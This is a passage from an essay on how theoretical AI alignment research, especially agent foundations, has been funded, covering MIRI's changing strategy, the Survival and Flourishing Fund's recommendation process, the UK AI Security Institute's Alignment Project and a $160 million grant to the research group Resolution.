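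In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it their main effort. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the research was moving too slowly for how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

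This is fairly strong evidence against the 2017 approach, because the two people who gave up on it had led it and had strong reasons to want it to succeed. The Danish study of reviewers found that people close to the work are most reliable when they are negative. But because the work was private, outsiders could not find out which of Soares's three explanations was right, or avoid repeating the mistake.

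MIRI continued its smaller agent foundations program and published some of the work. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

### Why the theorists left in 2024

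By 2023 MIRI's leaders had decided that the best hope was an international agreement to halt work on AI smarter than people, and they made policy and public communication their priority. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about its kind of work producing significant results in time. MIRI praised the research and reported no flaw in it. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

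MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Most of its researchers also didn't expect AGI immediately. Their median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll was nine years, but that is less than half the 20 to 30 years that the National Science Foundation's TRACES study measured between the peak of basic research and the innovations it led to.

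The 2024 decision is weaker evidence about the quality of the research than the 2020 one, because a funder who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with MIRI about the research and still hired the whole team.

### Theorists with separate grants

Abram Demski, one of the theorists who left MIRI, had been out of work for a little over a month when he asked readers for support in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He wrote that MIRI's decision about the team, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He opened an account for monthly donations but didn't expect it to become his main income. He also felt burned out by secret research, which he thought was slower because outsiders couldn't respond to it.

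Demski's main question is when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is a version of MIRI's old problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. Fallenstein and Kumar had addressed part of that problem.

Grants and donations eventually paid for Demski's work in 2025 and 2026. He published "Understanding Trust" with two people he had mentored, then "Communication & Trust". The first paper treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always has its intended effect. In the second, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is closer to the situation of a real machine. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. In January 2026 he was already looking for money for 2027.

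Some of the other mathematical work continued under new employers. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel while MIRI was moving away from mathematics.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds many of these theorists through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several recommenders each estimate how much good the next dollar would do after an applicant has received a given amount, and they don't have to agree on a list of grants. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software combines the estimates, and he can adjust the result.

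An example with invented scores shows why this can help theory. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between a theory group and a group that tests AI systems:

| Value of each extra $100,000 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group, according to an enthusiast | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory group, according to a skeptic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing group, according to both | 7 | 6 | 5 |

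The enthusiast gives the theory group its first $100,000 and the testing group the rest, while the skeptic gives everything to the testing group. A recommender who averaged their scores would also give the theory group nothing, because its first $100,000 would score 4, less than the testing group's third $100,000. Letting people recommend separately protects work that one judge values highly and others don't. ARPA-E's program directors did much the same when they favored proposals with one very high score.

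The fund uses both methods. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve recommenders in three tracks, plus a simulated one that averaged everyone's estimates. Some of its recommendations for work in or near agent foundations appear here beside the one for MIRI:

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average | Total |
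|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
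| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

The third track, on fairness, recommended nothing for any of them. The first six rows total about $1.44 million, or 4% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round. MIRI, which by then worked mainly on policy and communication, was recommended more than that, though most of its money was a pledge to match what other donors gave.

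MIRI's result resembles the enthusiast's choice in the example, since nearly all of it came from one track and the simulated average recommended nothing for MIRI. The theorists had broader support, in smaller amounts. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six people in the Main Track, which recommended about $554,000 for the theorists. The announcement gives totals only by track, so we can't tell whether Soares wanted to fund work that his own institute had stopped employing people to do. MIRI did agree to receive half of the Eisenstat program's money on the program's behalf.

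The method requires recommenders to estimate how a grant's value changes with its size, which suits theory because a single salary may account for most of that value. But the estimates are still opinions, and the fund doesn't give reasons for individual grants in its announcement.

### Public calls for proposals

In its 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set a high bar for conceptual work and for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. That bar excludes a lot of weak philosophy, but someone with a good idea and no results yet would also struggle to meet it.

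The UK AI Security Institute's fund, the Alignment Project, received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

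About 59% of shortlisted applicants received a grant. More than nine in ten rejections came at the first stage, before the institute had helped anyone explain an idea. Someone like Ralph Merkle, whose first proposal was hard to follow, would have been most at risk at this stage.

Theory-first programs also have difficulty meeting the feasibility and actionability criteria, because a researcher who doesn't yet have the right definitions can't easily show that the project can be done or say what an AI developer should do with the result. The institute still funded mathematics, learning theory and economics. In one project, economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what designers could gain by making an AI system forget things.

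Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a theoretical project that can be tested sooner. Training a neural network can lead to many different solutions, and nobody can predict which one. Their method is designed to reach solutions with known probabilities, and they plan to test whether it works at a meaningful scale and can steer training towards safer solutions. Ganguli also leads one of the Simons Foundation's newest collaborations, so two funders with different aims have chosen to support his work on learning.

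Companies that build advanced AI paid for part of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, partly to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. All these companies have an interest in making their products easier to control, but perhaps less in funding a theorem that shows a product can't be made safe.

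In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, which UK AISI expected to open that summer. But by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. By then, members of the team that had run the fund had left to start their own research organization.

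### A $160 million grant

That organization launched in June 2026 as Sequent and soon renamed itself Resolution. It says its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The theory uses geometry to explain what neural networks and similar models learn. Murfet and several others came from Timaeus, a small nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $276,000 for Timaeus the year before.

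In July Coefficient Giving granted the new organization, Resolution, up to $160 million, about eleven times the total it awarded MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016 Daniel Dewey alone spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda before Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI $500,000.

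Sequent's founders made a different case from MIRI's. They argued that, before superintelligence exists, experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence that it will be safe. They proposed pursuing several lines of theory and experiment at once, and acknowledged that all of them could fail. They also planned to automate much of the research. In their launch announcement, they wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because proofs help researchers decide which automated work to trust.

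The base grant is $108 million of the $160 million, and the other $52 million depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. This isn't staged funding in DARPA's sense, because the extra money doesn't depend on answering a research question. Coefficient Giving may well be checking progress in other ways, but it couldn't use these conditions to decide whether to stop funding the work, because an organization can hire quickly and use a lot of computing without getting any closer to a useful theory.

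The grant is also weak evidence of what Coefficient Giving thinks of agent foundations, because Resolution's theorists include people who study how neural networks learn, and they can test some of their ideas on existing models. Resolution's budget does include some money to pass on to other alignment researchers, though. The six recommendations for theorists in the 2025 table add up to less than 1% of Resolution's grant.

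By September Coefficient Giving was looking for more founders. Its call, *Project Tailwind*, invites them to take on critical problems in AI safety that nobody else is responsible for. This suits someone who wants to start an organization better than a theorist who needs to work undisturbed. Much more money may also be coming, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Theorists could then depend more on money made from the technology they worry about.

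### If there is little time left

Resolution's founders think superintelligence might arrive within a few years. If they are right, a theory that takes decades to develop looks useless, however good it is. A funder who agrees with them should prefer research that can improve the systems companies are training now.

Two readers defended theoretical research after MIRI's 2024 announcement. One said he had drafted an open letter asking MIRI to keep the team, because its research should be ready for when AI systems could help extend it. After talking to its members, he decided the team would be better off in an organization that believed in its work. The other reader asked why an institute campaigning for a pause wouldn't fund the research people would need to do during one.

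A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations. So time probably wasn't their only doubt. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that people shouldn't try to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to use a pause to make people smarter first.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Massachusetts, wants to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did with secrecy. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. Asked whether this approach is fast enough, RESI answers, "It has to be". It argues that fields can move quickly once the right people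 work on the right questions, and that definitions and proofs of impossibility can be useful before a complete theory exists.

Cryptography offers some support for this. Within about a year of the zero-knowledge paper's acceptance at a conference, others had greatly extended its main idea. But cryptography is a famous success that RESI's founders chose to learn from. Rashevsky was just as sure that biology could follow the example of physics. Cryptographers also had an easier task in one respect, since they could choose which mathematical problem to build a code on. AI developers have mostly settled on neural networks, which nobody designed to be easy to reason about.

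The argument from short timelines is much stronger if the date is certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory needs 20 more years of work at the present speed. A funder gives these chances for the arrival of superintelligence:

| Arrival | Chance | Theory ready after 20 years | Theory ready after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 years | 60% | Too late | Too late |
| Between 4 and 20 years | 30% | Too late | In time |
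| After 20 years | 10% | In time | In time |

At the present speed, the theory is ready in time in only 10% of cases. If AI makes the theorists five times as fast, the theory is ready in four years, and the chance that it is ready in time rises to 40%. A long pause could have the same effect without help from AI if it moved half of the cases in the first row to the last row.

But AI that speeds up theory will probably also speed up the development of more powerful AI. If superintelligence also arrives five times sooner, the theory is again ready in time in only 10% of cases. The reply therefore works only if AI helps theory more than it helps the companies' other research. Resolution expects theory to benefit because a proof, unlike a promising experiment, can be checked conclusively. That is plausible once someone has stated the theorem. But in agent foundations, researchers are often stuck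 because they don't yet have the right concepts, as MIRI noted in 2020, and a proof checker can't determine whether a definition of trust or agency is a good one.

Someone also has to know the subject when a pause begins. If the few people in agent foundations leave for lack of funding, their successors will have to spend part of the pause learning what Demski and Garrabrant already know. Keeping a handful of theorists at work costs little compared with the sums now available, so a funder can think it worthwhile without being confident that a pause will happen, though the same argument can't justify a large program.

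### What a theorem says about its author

By mid-2026 the strongest AI systems could make nontrivial progress on theory, and Resolution gave this as a reason for starting then. RESI plans to use them from the start to test definitions and to write and check proofs.

A correct proof is as valuable as ever, but it is now weaker evidence about the person whose name is on the paper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of good theory programs and 10% of bad ones used to prove a hard theorem within three years. Such a theorem had a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raised a program's chance of success from 5% to about 17%. If AI lifts the shares to 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the theorem raises the chance only to about 7%. For a program that still has no theorem, the chance falls to 2.6%, compared with 3.4% before. This could unfairly hurt researchers who are still working out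 what to prove.

Funders could adapt by testing how well applicants understand their own theorems. An hour of questions about why a theorist chose one definition over others would cost far less than a mistaken grant, and a polished explanation written by an AI wouldn't help the applicant much. The funder would still need someone who knows enough to ask good questions.

Choosing a question worth answering may be harder for AI than proving a stated claim. For example, an AI system given the definition of a logical inductor might now be able to prove that one exists. But MIRI's researchers first had to come up with the idea behind that definition in 2016, which was to judge a reasoner by whether traders could make unlimited money from its mistakes.
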